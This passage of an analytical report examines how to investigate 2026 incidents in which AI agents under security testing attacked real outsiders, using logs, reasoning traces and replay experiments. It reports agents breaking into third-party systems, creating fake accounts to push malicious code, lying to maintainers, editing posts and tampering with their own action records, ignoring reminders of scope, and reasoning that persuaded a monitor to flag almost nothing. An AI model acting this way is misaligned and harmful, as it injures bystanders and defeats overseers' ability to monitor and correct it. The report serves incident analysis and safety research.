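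By this test, nobody at OpenAI directed the attack on Hugging Face. The instructions limited the agents to one specific flaw, and the agents came up with the idea of looking on Hugging Face themselves. But OpenAI's decisions made the attack more likely. The company had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it had set tasks that were probably impossible. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using an improvised message board, and had advised that there was no need to stop it. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym if they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products.

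Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the incident differs from the Morris worm, an experiment that got out of control in 1988 and disabled thousands of computers. Robert Morris, a graduate student, argued that he had not meant to cause damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he had intended the unauthorised access. But Morris had written and released a program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI's staff had set up a test they believed was sealed off from the internet, and the agents decided to enter Hugging Face.

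Agents in this incident also gave orders to one another, a source of direction that the older frameworks do not cover. A quarter of the agents in METR's sample joined at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or divided it up. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate in certain settings, so some may have treated a message on the board much like an instruction from a user. Others cited the group as a reason to override their own doubts. One noted that the attack was outside its intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

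The transcript of such an agent's run may show only that it received an order and complied. To find out why the group wanted Hugging Face's data, an investigator has to follow the messages back to the agent that first proposed looking there. The investigator also has to determine whether the agent that received the order would have attacked without being asked.

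## What the action log and the written reasoning show

An investigator can trace an order back through other agents' messages only if someone kept the messages. Evidence about agents is easy to lose, partly because testers build environments they expect to throw away. In the research model's incident, the evaluation shut down the target machine after 24 hours, before anyone knew there was something to investigate.

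### What has to be preserved

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes of incidents into system factors, such as a model's training data; contextual factors, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and cognitive factors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, they want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and to give them to investigators on request. Public reports usually omit this material because much of it is sensitive.

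Keeping logs may not be enough. In a session abstract published by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity warns that forensics "collapse without a reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". He presumably means a record of everything needed to rerun the agent under the same conditions.

The record of the 2026 intrusions starts with the agents' instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduce the system prompt from the AISI incident, which included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". Some of the persistence that looks like a trait of the model may therefore have come from following this instruction. The agent's working notes also listed a few machines as out of scope, so it had at least a partial idea of the limits of its permission.

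The record should also cover what the harness did. Without evidence that the abort command had failed, the early version of Opus 4.6 would appear to have recognised that its task was impossible and then broken into a stranger's machine anyway. The record should include time and token limits because they explain why a run ended. Mythos 5 ran out of time while preparing another package, and an investigator who didn't know about the time limit might think it had decided to stop. The developer also has to keep the exact checkpoint so that it can be rerun.

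Investigators should use the full text of the written reasoning. Outside testers may see only a summary written by a second model, and Willison reproduces a diagram in which AISI labels its quotation from the agent's reasoning as summarised. The agent's remark about timing the support from its second account may therefore not be in its own words. Summaries can also mislead more seriously. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with summarised reasoning, between 15% and 45% of the transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. A similar refusal appeared in the original run. The researchers think the summarising model was refusing to summarise, but an investigator could easily mistake these refusals for the agent's own second thoughts. They used only the full text when they analysed reasoning.

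Investigators also need every compaction summary, because a summary can state an agent's guess as fact. In the AISI incident, the summary called real people "personas" and stated that one maintainer was an AI agent. The agent had inferred this from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, but after the compaction its context presented the inference as an established finding. Järviniemi and colleagues had to rewrite these passages in neutral terms before using the summary in experiments.

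Some evidence lies outside the tester's systems. The AISI agent edited its own posts after someone challenged them, so the final versions differ from what the maintainers had read. Testers who help a platform remove what an agent left behind should first save copies and the edit history.

### When the bystander first appears

Investigators can use action numbers to tell when a bystander entered the plan. Opus 4.7 worked on other things until it found the real company at action 1,816 of about 2,070. Mythos 5 settled on its malicious package by action 69, but the security vendor could not have been part of its plan until the vendor's scanner installed the package more than 1,300 actions later. The AISI agent found the software project through a keyword search and then built its plan around it.

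These dates help show whether the agent set out to reach a bystander, turned to it as a substitute, or found it by chance. An agent with a grievance against the company that Opus 4.7 attacked would probably not have spent 1,800 actions on a different target. Dates are less useful for showing whether the harm was the agent's goal or a means to another goal, because an agent could develop a wish to do damage or discover a useful database late in a run.

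An investigator should record when each name first appeared in a tool's output and when the agent first used it in its reasoning. The agent could have known whose system it was in once the name appeared, and by the time it used the name it knew it, though not necessarily what it implied. In the research model's run, a real company's name appeared between actions 1,100 and 1,237, while the model was working through neighbouring applications, and the model recognised the company as real at action 1,238. Any intrusion after the name appeared but before the model recognised the company as real would look more like negligence, in the legal sense, than knowledge.

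The agent's research on a victim shows how it thought the victim could be useful. The AISI agent's notes covered the maintainers' public activity, their email service and their use of AI coding tools, all of which are relevant to getting a message read or a code change accepted. An agent that wanted to hurt the maintainers would have had more use for information about what they valued or feared. Research also exposes an agent to evidence that people are real, which makes it harder to attribute a later mistake to a lack of information.

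### Effort and unneeded harm

Comparing the effort an agent spends on different targets is more informative than counting its attempts. Opus 4.7 directed about 1,800 actions at the intended target and about 150 at the real company. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish its package and only about 100 actions collecting and using other people's credentials. It then went back to preparing a package for its fictional target. Both agents spent most of their effort pursuing the flag. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that either agent wanted to harm its victims as an end in itself, because breaking into a poorly protected system takes few actions whatever the motive.

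Harm that the task did not require is the sign most likely to reveal that an agent had a different aim. To find it, an investigator can check what the agent gained from each harmful step and whether it used the gain. Opus 4.7 copied the users' email addresses and used them to make a list of possible flags. The research model's remote-control script and early Opus 4.6's changes to a stranger's security settings did not produce a flag, but they made it easier to keep searching. These steps were therefore instrumental, even if a careful human tester would not have taken them.

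Nobody has established why Opus 4.7 deleted an account. Anthropic places the deletion at actions 1,911 and 1,912, together with the retrieval of chat histories. The model may have been trying out the application's functions to see which would return data, without caring what they did, or it may have wanted to damage something. If it wanted to do damage, we would expect more deletions, because it had a list of 433 users and kept its access for about another 50 actions. Anthropic's timeline mentions only one deleted account, which looks more like carelessness.

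### Giving up and stopping

Early Opus 4.6 tried to abort eight times, which is evidence that it wasn't aiming to harm the third party. The attempts don't show concern for the third party, though, because the model first tried to leave when its own target became unreachable, before it had found the third party's machine. An investigator should compare the reason an agent gives for quitting with what it knew at the time.

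The absence of such attempts is evidence only if the agent had a way to quit. The research model had no way to quit when its target disappeared, so its long search for another target is weak evidence that it was determined to carry on whatever the consequences.

Stopping on recognising a real company is more informative, because it connects the agent's conduct to a particular belief. The research model attacked its neighbours while it thought they were other contestants' targets, and stopped when it recognised a real company. At that moment, at least, the fact that the owner was an outsider affected what it did. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued, so a belief that the company was invented was not what allowed it to attack. Mythos 5 never clearly recognised a real company, and its log alone can't show what it would have done if it had.

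A log of actions often doesn't show why an agent stopped. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated security challenges in which they could attack outsiders, and read the reasoning of those that held back. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and several others mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly gave up because of practical barriers, such as a registration page they could not get past. A run by Opus 5 and a run by Mythos 5 might both end without an attack, but the Mythos 5 run would probably have led to one on a website with weaker defences.

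### Concealment

The AISI agent's behaviour after the public warning is the clearest case of concealment. It told a worried reader, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). It also edited its earlier posts, thanked its own second account for the "independent verification" of the code, and left a fake automated message for the next AI agent saying that the change already had approval. UK AISI adds that the agent considered adopting a new identity to continue.

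The agent denied what its code did and removed the signs of it, so it knew that a reader would object. That rules out an accident as far as the code is concerned. It doesn't establish that the agent thought the reader was a real person, as the earlier comparison with scripted reviewers showed. The agent also kept promoting the change after the warning, when withdrawing it would have been the safest way to avoid further attention. It was therefore hiding what the code did in order to get it accepted, which makes the deception instrumental.

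None of Anthropic's four incidents involved an attempt to hide evidence. An agent might leave such an open record because it believes everything is simulated, because it believes it has permission, or because it doesn't care, so the lack of concealment doesn't establish innocence. Anthropic's agents may also have had less reason to hide anything, since Anthropic's account mentions no bystander confronting them while they worked. The lack of concealment does count against the hypothesis that the agents knew their testers would disapprove and were trying to keep the testers from finding out.

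It therefore matters whom an agent hides from. According to UK AISI, the AISI agent lied to maintainers and other users of GitHub. Some of OpenAI's agents instead tampered with the record of their own actions, which they expected a scorer to read. Lying to a victim can be part of the assigned task, as when a tester asks for a simulated phishing attack, so hiding from the tester is better evidence that an agent knows it is breaking the rules.

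An agent may disguise its identity or location only as a side effect of trying to gain access, which an investigator might mistake for an attempt to avoid being traced. The AISI agent used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and UK AISI found that it did so to get around restrictions on its access to GitHub. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 used a disposable email address because the Python registry had not blocked that provider.

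### What the agents wrote about their surroundings

The action log doesn't show what an agent believed, but the chain of thought can at least show which questions the agent considered. Anthropic had a model classify the early Opus 4.6's reasoning passage by passage. In 87% of the passages, Opus treated the attacks as directed at the exercise's own infrastructure. It never described the environment as simulated or questioned whether the attacks were authorised, and it raised the possibility of an unrelated third party in only 1% of passages. At action 904, for example, it remarked that the machines it had found were probably not part of its challenge. By action 1,271 it was arguing that they probably were, because they had all started at the same time.

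These counts distinguish two mistakes that are easy to confuse. Early Opus 4.6 assumed that the systems it could reach were part of the exercise and gave very little thought to whether they might not be, though it did not think it was in a toy world. Mythos 5 wrote about a simulated internet throughout and interpreted new evidence to fit that belief. For example, when security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

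To test whether such statements were reasonable, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs of the agent's tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies labelled 79% of the outputs as real. During the incident, the agent had clearly identified only three, about 1%, as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and taken no position on the other 27%.

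Nobody asked the agent the question during the run, which could explain part of this gap, but not much of it. Among the outputs on which the agent took a position, it read fewer than 2% as real. The same model was able to recognise the evidence, but something about its situation kept it from doing so.

The research model showed a smaller gap than Mythos 5. Separate copies read 66% of the evidence from its long deliberation as pointing to the real internet. In the original run, the model had read 31% that way, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, so it was at least keeping open the possibility that it was on the real internet. The comparison with Mythos 5 is rough because Anthropic looked only at the period when the research model was actively investigating the question.

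The agents had good reason to doubt signs that they were on the real internet, since Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. Suppose an agent starts out at odds of 1,000 to 1 that its environment is simulated, and each output it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It would be right to dismiss the first two outputs. But ten independent outputs multiply the odds that it is on the real internet by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, making the two possibilities about equally likely. An agent that is still dismissing each output after several hundred is judging each one separately instead of combining the evidence.

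An agent could argue that convincing outputs are not independent evidence that the internet is real, because whoever built one convincing imitation would have built others. A perfect replica of the internet would produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output could count as evidence against it. The research model came close to this view when it imagined a "hermetically sealed replica". But such a replica is unlikely from the start, because hardly anyone would copy the whole internet for a security exercise. The model was also inconsistent, because it treated an unusually fast reply as a sign of simulation, although a perfect replica would have matched the real internet's speed too.

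### Arguments that all point the same way

Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer in the AISI incident was real. From the answers, they collected 15 types of justification that they judged clearly invalid. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The table lists some of them, with the share of answers in which each appeared.

| Reason for thinking the maintainer was simulated | Share of answers | Why it is invalid |
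|---|---|---|
| The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Human developers who use such assistants have these files too |
| Machines in the exercise looked up common web services | 86% | The lookups had no particular connection with this maintainer |
| The exercise must have a reliable solution | 34% | This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution |
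| The project matched the theme of the exercise | 21% | The agent had found it by searching for that theme |
| Dates in the environment were in 2026 | 12% | It was 2026 |
| Independent sources agreed with one another | 1% | Agreement is evidence against a simulation |

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5's reasoning was motivated, probably by a drive to complete the task, because each mistake made it seem acceptable to continue. An agent that simply reasoned badly would also make mistakes that favored stopping. Lack of ability is not a good explanation either, since Mythos 5 produced more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did.

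The case is strong, but the researchers knew that the maintainer was real, and people tend to be lenient towards bad arguments for a conclusion they know to be true. Someone who did not know the answer could check for this by judging the arguments with the conclusions removed. A model that answers "simulated" more often also has more chances to give bad reasons for it, so the totals partly reflect how often each model answered wrongly. The counts also come from answers to questions, not from the chain of thought during the attack. A preliminary look at the reasoning Mythos 5 wrote before it answered found similar patterns.

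Even a bad argument is a sign that the agent considered the question. In the replays of the AISI incident, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In one passage, Mythos 5 warned itself to be careful because a real user was active in a discussion, then called the discussion "presumably staged" while still noting that the other user was real. Such a passage is evidence of recklessness because the agent was aware of the risk. A run without any such reasoning is closer to negligence, provided that the agent wrote down what it was considering.

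### Why written reasoning can mislead

A model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the other cases, an investigator reading the transcript would have found an argument that looked complete but omitted the hint that had changed the answer.

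Later models can also leave the most important reasoning out of what they write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader but wrote nothing about this in its scratchpad. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions of that model. Even so, the absence of any mention of concealment in a chain of thought doesn't prove that there was none.

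Some parts of a chain of thought deserve more trust than others. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs in order to work something out from reasoning that merely accompanies an answer. When a task is hard enough that the model has to write out the steps, it has difficulty hiding them. By this test, the AISI agent's plan to post its second account's support a few minutes after its own denial is good evidence, because the agent needed to work out the timing and then acted on it. The statement "this is a simulation" is weaker evidence, because it made the next step permissible but the agent could have taken every technical step without it.

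An investigator can test whether an agent held a stated belief by checking whether the rest of its behavior fits that belief. One might expect an agent convinced that its surroundings were simulated to stop raising the question. Anthropic found five passages in which Mythos 5 came across a sign that it was on the real internet and concluded that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. At action 60, for instance, it observed that a public service worked fully, "simulated or real", and moved on. These passages suggest that the question was less settled, and less important to Mythos 5, than its confident statements elsewhere imply. They don't show that it knowingly accepted harm, because none of them came while it was considering a harmful action.

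### When the reasoning persuades the reader

Written reasoning can mislead its readers, including automated monitors. Anthropic tested whether its Opus 4.8-based monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have caught the incidents. When the monitor could see Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the argument that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

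Removing the reasoning does not always help the monitor. In the research model's run, the monitor would have caught the incident with the reasoning included, but probably only because the model recognised the harm and wrote about it. With only the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged nothing. A separate Anthropic system, which decides whether to allow each action before it happens, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. The research model's attack looked to that system much like ordinary work on a capture-the-flag task.

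Earlier research had made the written reasoning look more useful. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that a monitor caught 95% of a model's cheating on programming tasks when it could read the chain of thought, compared with 60% from actions alone. That model often wrote openly that it was going to cheat, whereas Mythos 5 wrote that it was doing nothing wrong. An investigator should therefore review a transcript first without the reasoning and then with it, and look most closely at passages where the reasoning makes an action seem more innocent.

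The same caution applies to the models used as graders, which produced most of the figures above. Anthropic relied heavily on automated graders to classify reasoning and answers. Its researchers designed the graders and read flagged passages, but could not check everything. Reading only flagged passages reveals false alarms but not misses. This matters for findings such as the one that 0% of early Opus 4.6's passages questioned authorisation. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to classify all their results, although it was also one of the models they were testing.

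Graders can judge better if they don't see the agent's arguments. In one check, Järviniemi and colleagues gave Opus 5 only the tool calls and results from 25 replayed attacks and told it to ignore the agent's claims. It found evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a link in one. A grader that had first read Mythos 5's arguments might have accepted them as readily as Anthropic's monitor did.

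Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in single percentages, and the figures for Mythos 5 show why. Anthropic reports three cases as 1.1% of all actions, but that percentage implies a total of about 270, and the run had 1,881, so the count seems to cover only part of the transcript. If the grader missed one real case in every hundred passages, the true rate would be about double the reported 1.1%, but the gap between 1% and 79% would barely change.

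## Replaying the incident with changed facts

In 2025, Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, seemingly to protect themselves. The instructions had asked them to finish a series of maths problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda repeated the experiment but told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models they tested stopped resisting. Self-preservation would have given the models the same reason to resist under either version, so the ambiguous instructions were the better explanation.

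Researchers can apply the same approach to written reasoning. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) cuts a chain of thought at a chosen sentence, has the model write a different one, and counts how often the final decision changes. In scenarios where a model could blackmail someone, its sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did. Sentences that researchers inserted had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model had written.

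Both studies use resampling, which means rerunning a model many times from a chosen point in a transcript, often after editing what it has seen.

### How a replay works

Suppose an investigator wants to know whether Opus 4.7 attacked the real company because it thought it had permission. The investigator copies the transcript up to a decision point, such as when Opus 4.7 finds the company's site, and changes one fact, perhaps by adding a notice that forbids access. Opus 4.7 then continues from the edited copy, say 50 times, and from an unedited copy another 50 times. Its commands must not reach the real company, so a second model generates a plausible result for each one. A third model reads every continuation and records whether Opus 4.7 attacked. If it attacked much less often with the notice, the notice caused the drop.

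The unedited runs are necessary because a model does not do the same thing every time, so the original incident is only one possible outcome. The rates also depend on what the grader counts and how many turns the model gets. Anthropic found that, at action 67 of the Mythos 5 transcript, the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of unedited runs in one experiment and went ahead in about 77% in another. An investigator should therefore compare rates only within the same experiment.

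Different explanations of an attack predict different results, and more than one can be true of the same agent:

| Why the agent attacked | What replays should show |
|---|---|
| It thought its surroundings were simulated | It stops when it has proof that the target is real |
| It thought it had permission | It stops when a notice forbids access, but not when it has proof that the target is real |
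| It saw no acceptable way to end the run | It quits when it has one |
| It was carrying on with what it had begun | It stops more readily from an earlier point, or after a recent reminder |
| It wanted the flag and accepted the harm | It stops when the harm no longer helps it get the flag |
| It wanted the harm itself | It continues even when the harm no longer helps |

### Evidence that the internet is real

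Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to publishing its package. The researchers edited the tool output to make the internet look more real or more fake, for example by adding details of genuine or false security certificates, then let the model take five more turns.

At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs without evidence of realism and 88% of runs with it. It acted in about 45% of runs either way. At action 58, it acted in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, with no clear difference between the conditions. In one replay, it wrote "proceeding regardless" after noting that the package index looked real or was a very complete simulation.

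This counts against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because it was sure nothing was real. It is weaker evidence that the model would knowingly harm people. After some of these replays, Anthropic asked whether the model's actions might affect real people or systems. The model said they would or might in 17% of answers with evidence of realism, 10% without any edit, and 3% with evidence of a simulation. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap. The model acknowledged that the target could be real much more often than it acknowledged that anyone could get hurt.

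In a blunter edit, Anthropic added a line to the tool output stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line present, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. An agent that wanted to harm strangers would have had no reason to stop on learning that they were real, so this is good evidence that harming real people was not its goal. But network tools don't normally report that a host isn't a replica, so the model may have taken the line as a warning from its testers and stopped because of their wishes rather than the danger.

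Replays of the research model's run make its decision to stop look less reassuring. In the original run, the model recognised a real company at action 1,238 and withdrew. Anthropic restarted the run from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions. It withdrew in only 5.5% of the replays, and in none when the company's name was fictitious. Recognising the company therefore mattered but was rarely enough to make the model stop, so the company was lucky that it did in the original run.

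How lucky it was that the model stopped depends on whether each further stretch of actions gave it a new chance to stop, which the replays don't measure. If every ten actions brought a fresh 5.5% chance, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions and would almost certainly stop within 1,000. If the same considerations instead led it to the same decision each time, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

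The researchers also wrote the first sentence of the model's next piece of reasoning, a technique called prefilling. The model withdrew every time they wrote that the situation was real, and never when they wrote that the internet was simulated. A neutral sentence raised the withdrawal rate from 5.5% to 14%. Interrupting the model's reasoning can therefore change its behaviour regardless of the inserted sentence's content, but this effect is far too small to explain the jump to 100%.

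In replays of the earlier period, when the research model was testing whether its internet was real, it wrongly concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the targets were real, it recognised them as real and never attacked them. But it then always looked for other targets that might be simulated. Because it had no way to abandon the task, it was likely to mistake the next machine it found for a simulated one.

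### Permission, reminders and blocked actions

Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so Anthropic expected further proof to make no difference. The researchers compared a registration record showing that the business was years old with two edits about permission:

| Edit | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned, or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
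|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record of a years-old business | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Notice in the company's system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| Operator's note that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The published percentages are all consistent with 48 runs per condition. If so, the difference between 69% and 67% is one run, while the notice prevented 22 attacks or intrusive visits. The registration record is also a useful control, because it shows that adding text to the transcript does not by itself make the model less likely to attack or intrude.

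An agent that attacked because it thought it had permission would be expected to behave this way. So would an agent that had never considered permission, and Opus 4.7 hardly ever raised the question unprompted. The replays show that a prohibition would have worked, but not that the model had any belief about permission before it read one. They are also evidence against an aim of harming the company, since an agent with that aim would have little reason to respect the notice.

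For Mythos 5, Anthropic tested a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It placed the reminder at different distances before a harmful action:

| Turns between the reminder and the replay | Runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw it in the other two incidents it studied in depth. The method probably exaggerates the effect. If the reminder is inserted three turns before the replay starts, the transcript in between shows the agent carrying on as though it had never read the reminder. Most agents that had really received it would have stopped at once. The model may be inferring from its own apparent conduct that the reminder did not apply.

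An agent may still continue an attack because it has already started. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in the October analyses of the AISI incident, recognising harm early made attacks less common, but attacks that had begun almost never stopped. An investigator who finds that an agent ignored an old warning should therefore test whether it would have obeyed a new one before concluding that it did not care.

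Anthropic also ran a few replays in which its safety system for coding agents blocked an action. Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the company and went back to gathering information, apparently taking the block as a sign that it should not proceed. The research model rarely tried to continue. Mythos 5 treated the block more like a technical obstacle, often trying something similar and getting blocked again.

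### A permitted way to quit

In another set of replays, Anthropic told the research model that it could use a command to end the task if a failure in the environment made the task impossible. The model would have to give a valid reason, and it would not be penalised. It had lacked this option in the original incident.

The model quit within four turns in every run that restarted from the point where it discovered that the target was gone. When runs restarted from the point where it had been debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of them. It was therefore less likely to quit once it had started looking for another way forward, even when given more turns.

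The lack of a way to quit was clearly one cause of the incident. The result also makes it unlikely that the model was looking for an excuse to break into other systems, because it readily gave up the chance. But it had not yet found its neighbours at either point, so its willingness to quit is weak evidence of how it would weigh a stranger's interests against a flag it could reach.

### AISI's edited summaries

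Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the AISI incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code change. They compacted the transcript into a summary and wrote 16 corrections that they could add to it, as if the model had learned these facts earlier in the run. Some corrections addressed whether the situation was real, for example by noting that the maintainers' accounts were much older than the exercise. Others addressed scope, for example by noting that the task had never named these people. One stated that the attack would have consequences for real people.

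The researchers tested nine versions of the summary, each with an even number of corrections from 0 to 16, and varied which corrections they included. They ran 25 continuations of each version, for a total of 225 per model, and each continuation lasted up to 50 turns. In a second arm, they gave the model the same summaries but asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise instead of letting it resume work.

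With about four corrections, Mythos 5 already answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 corrections, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (95% confidence interval about 86% to 100%).

The researchers then added a section telling the model that the maintainers were real and that it must not attack them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, exact 95% confidence interval about 3% to 31%). Järviniemi and colleagues rightly find this concerning, but the prohibition also prevented most of the attacks, which 16 factual corrections had failed to do. Similarly, further facts about the company did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, but it followed an instruction to leave the company alone.

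A prohibition may work less well when it forbids something the agent needs to reach the flag. Some instructions in the original AISI tests mistakenly prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with this error, the model tried to attack the forbidden network. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, and those agents faced a different decision from the one in the replays.

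Two features of the experiment make continued attacks more likely. The summary still contained the agent's earlier work, including a false account, prepared code and a ranked list of next steps, so the replays test whether Mythos 5 would abandon a plan, not whether it would adopt one. Preparing to attack also counts as "attacking". Neither feature explains why the model's answers changed so much while its conduct stayed the same, since it had the same summary in both arms.

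One explanation is that the question directed the model's attention to harm, which it might not have considered while working. In that case its fault would be closer to negligence than to knowledge. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the training information needed to test this.

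Other models showed the same gap. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 clearly acted against their own answers.

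Across ten models, 42% of the continuations counted as attacks. The models that held back usually left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place, so a bystander could still have been exposed.

### Whether the harm was still useful

A tester can most directly tell whether harm is an end or a means by making the harm useless, or by offering an equally good route that harms nobody, and seeing whether the agent still causes the harm. Anthropic (2026) describes a suitable incident. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. A tester could replay the run with the maintainer accepting the code just before the agent publishes. If the agent still published the attack, the aim of changing his mind could not fully explain it.

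The 2026 replays came closest to this when AISI told Mythos 5, in one of 16 corrections, that nothing in the exercise used the maintainer's software, so the attack would not lead to the flag. The model still attacked in all 25 runs that included all 16 corrections. On its face, that looks like an agent that wanted the harm for its own sake.

The evidence does not support that conclusion, because Mythos 5 seems not to have accepted the correction. Järviniemi and colleagues interrupted these 25 runs after every turn to ask about the maintainer and the attack. The longer the model had been attacking, the more often it said that the attack would help it solve the task, and the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. An agent that wrongly believes a harmful step is useful is still using the harm as a means. A tester therefore has to convince the agent that the harm is useless, and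 adding a sentence to its notes may not be enough.

The researchers did not report the effect of this correction on its own. They varied which corrections appeared, so they could compare runs with and without it. The comparison would show little difference for Mythos 5, which kept attacking whatever the summary contained, but the other models' behaviour varied more.

The substitutes that agents looked for are more informative. Once Mythos 5 had unambiguous evidence that the package registry was real, it sometimes searched for a simulated one, and the research model always searched for simulated targets. Both were trying to take the step that might produce the flag without harming real victims. This is the expected behavior if the harm was a means or a side effect, and it is hard to reconcile with a wish to harm outsiders.

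None of the published replays gave an agent the flag or offered it two equally good routes, only one of them harmful. For Opus 4.7, the obvious place to supply the flag would be just before action 1,911, where it deleted a user's account. If it kept deleting things after it had the flag, that would be evidence of a different aim, while stopping immediately would suggest that it had only been looking for the flag.

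### From a few transcripts to many scenarios

Thousands of replays from one transcript still describe only one situation, and a model may behave differently in another. Anthropic showed this when it put newer models into the old transcripts at three decision points and sampled a single turn. Opus 5 declined to proceed in 100% of runs where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, but in almost none where the research model had started on its neighbours. Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining in about 85% and 75% of runs at those two points and in 82% where Opus 4.7 had found the real company.

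These models were also continuing another model's work. Opus 5 might never have reached the research model's position by itself, or it might have reached a worse one. Testers need to start a model from scratch in many different situations to learn about its general tendencies.

The 100 simulated challenges that Järviniemi and colleagues ran came closer to this. Each gave the model a target within scope and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how far it went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code:

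| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Wrote that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |

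The fabrication figures for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 come from 100 additional runs each, for which the researchers had the full reasoning. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because its reasoning was so long that 153 of its 200 runs ran out of context before reaching the turn limit.

Mythos 5's conduct in the AISI incident was therefore not peculiar to one transcript. The attacking runs also give some evidence of awareness, since the share with explicit reasoning about real-world harm ranged from 40% for Mythos 5 to 99% for GPT-6 Astra. Some agents accepted possible side effects on people other than their target, which counts as a foreseen side effect in the grid of aim and awareness. Some treated a routine message telling them to continue as authorisation to attack, which counts as a mistake about permission.

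Anthropic built its own replications, in which an automated tester constructs the environment and tries to draw out bad behaviour. In a capture-the-flag task that could not be solved within its scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, in only 22%.

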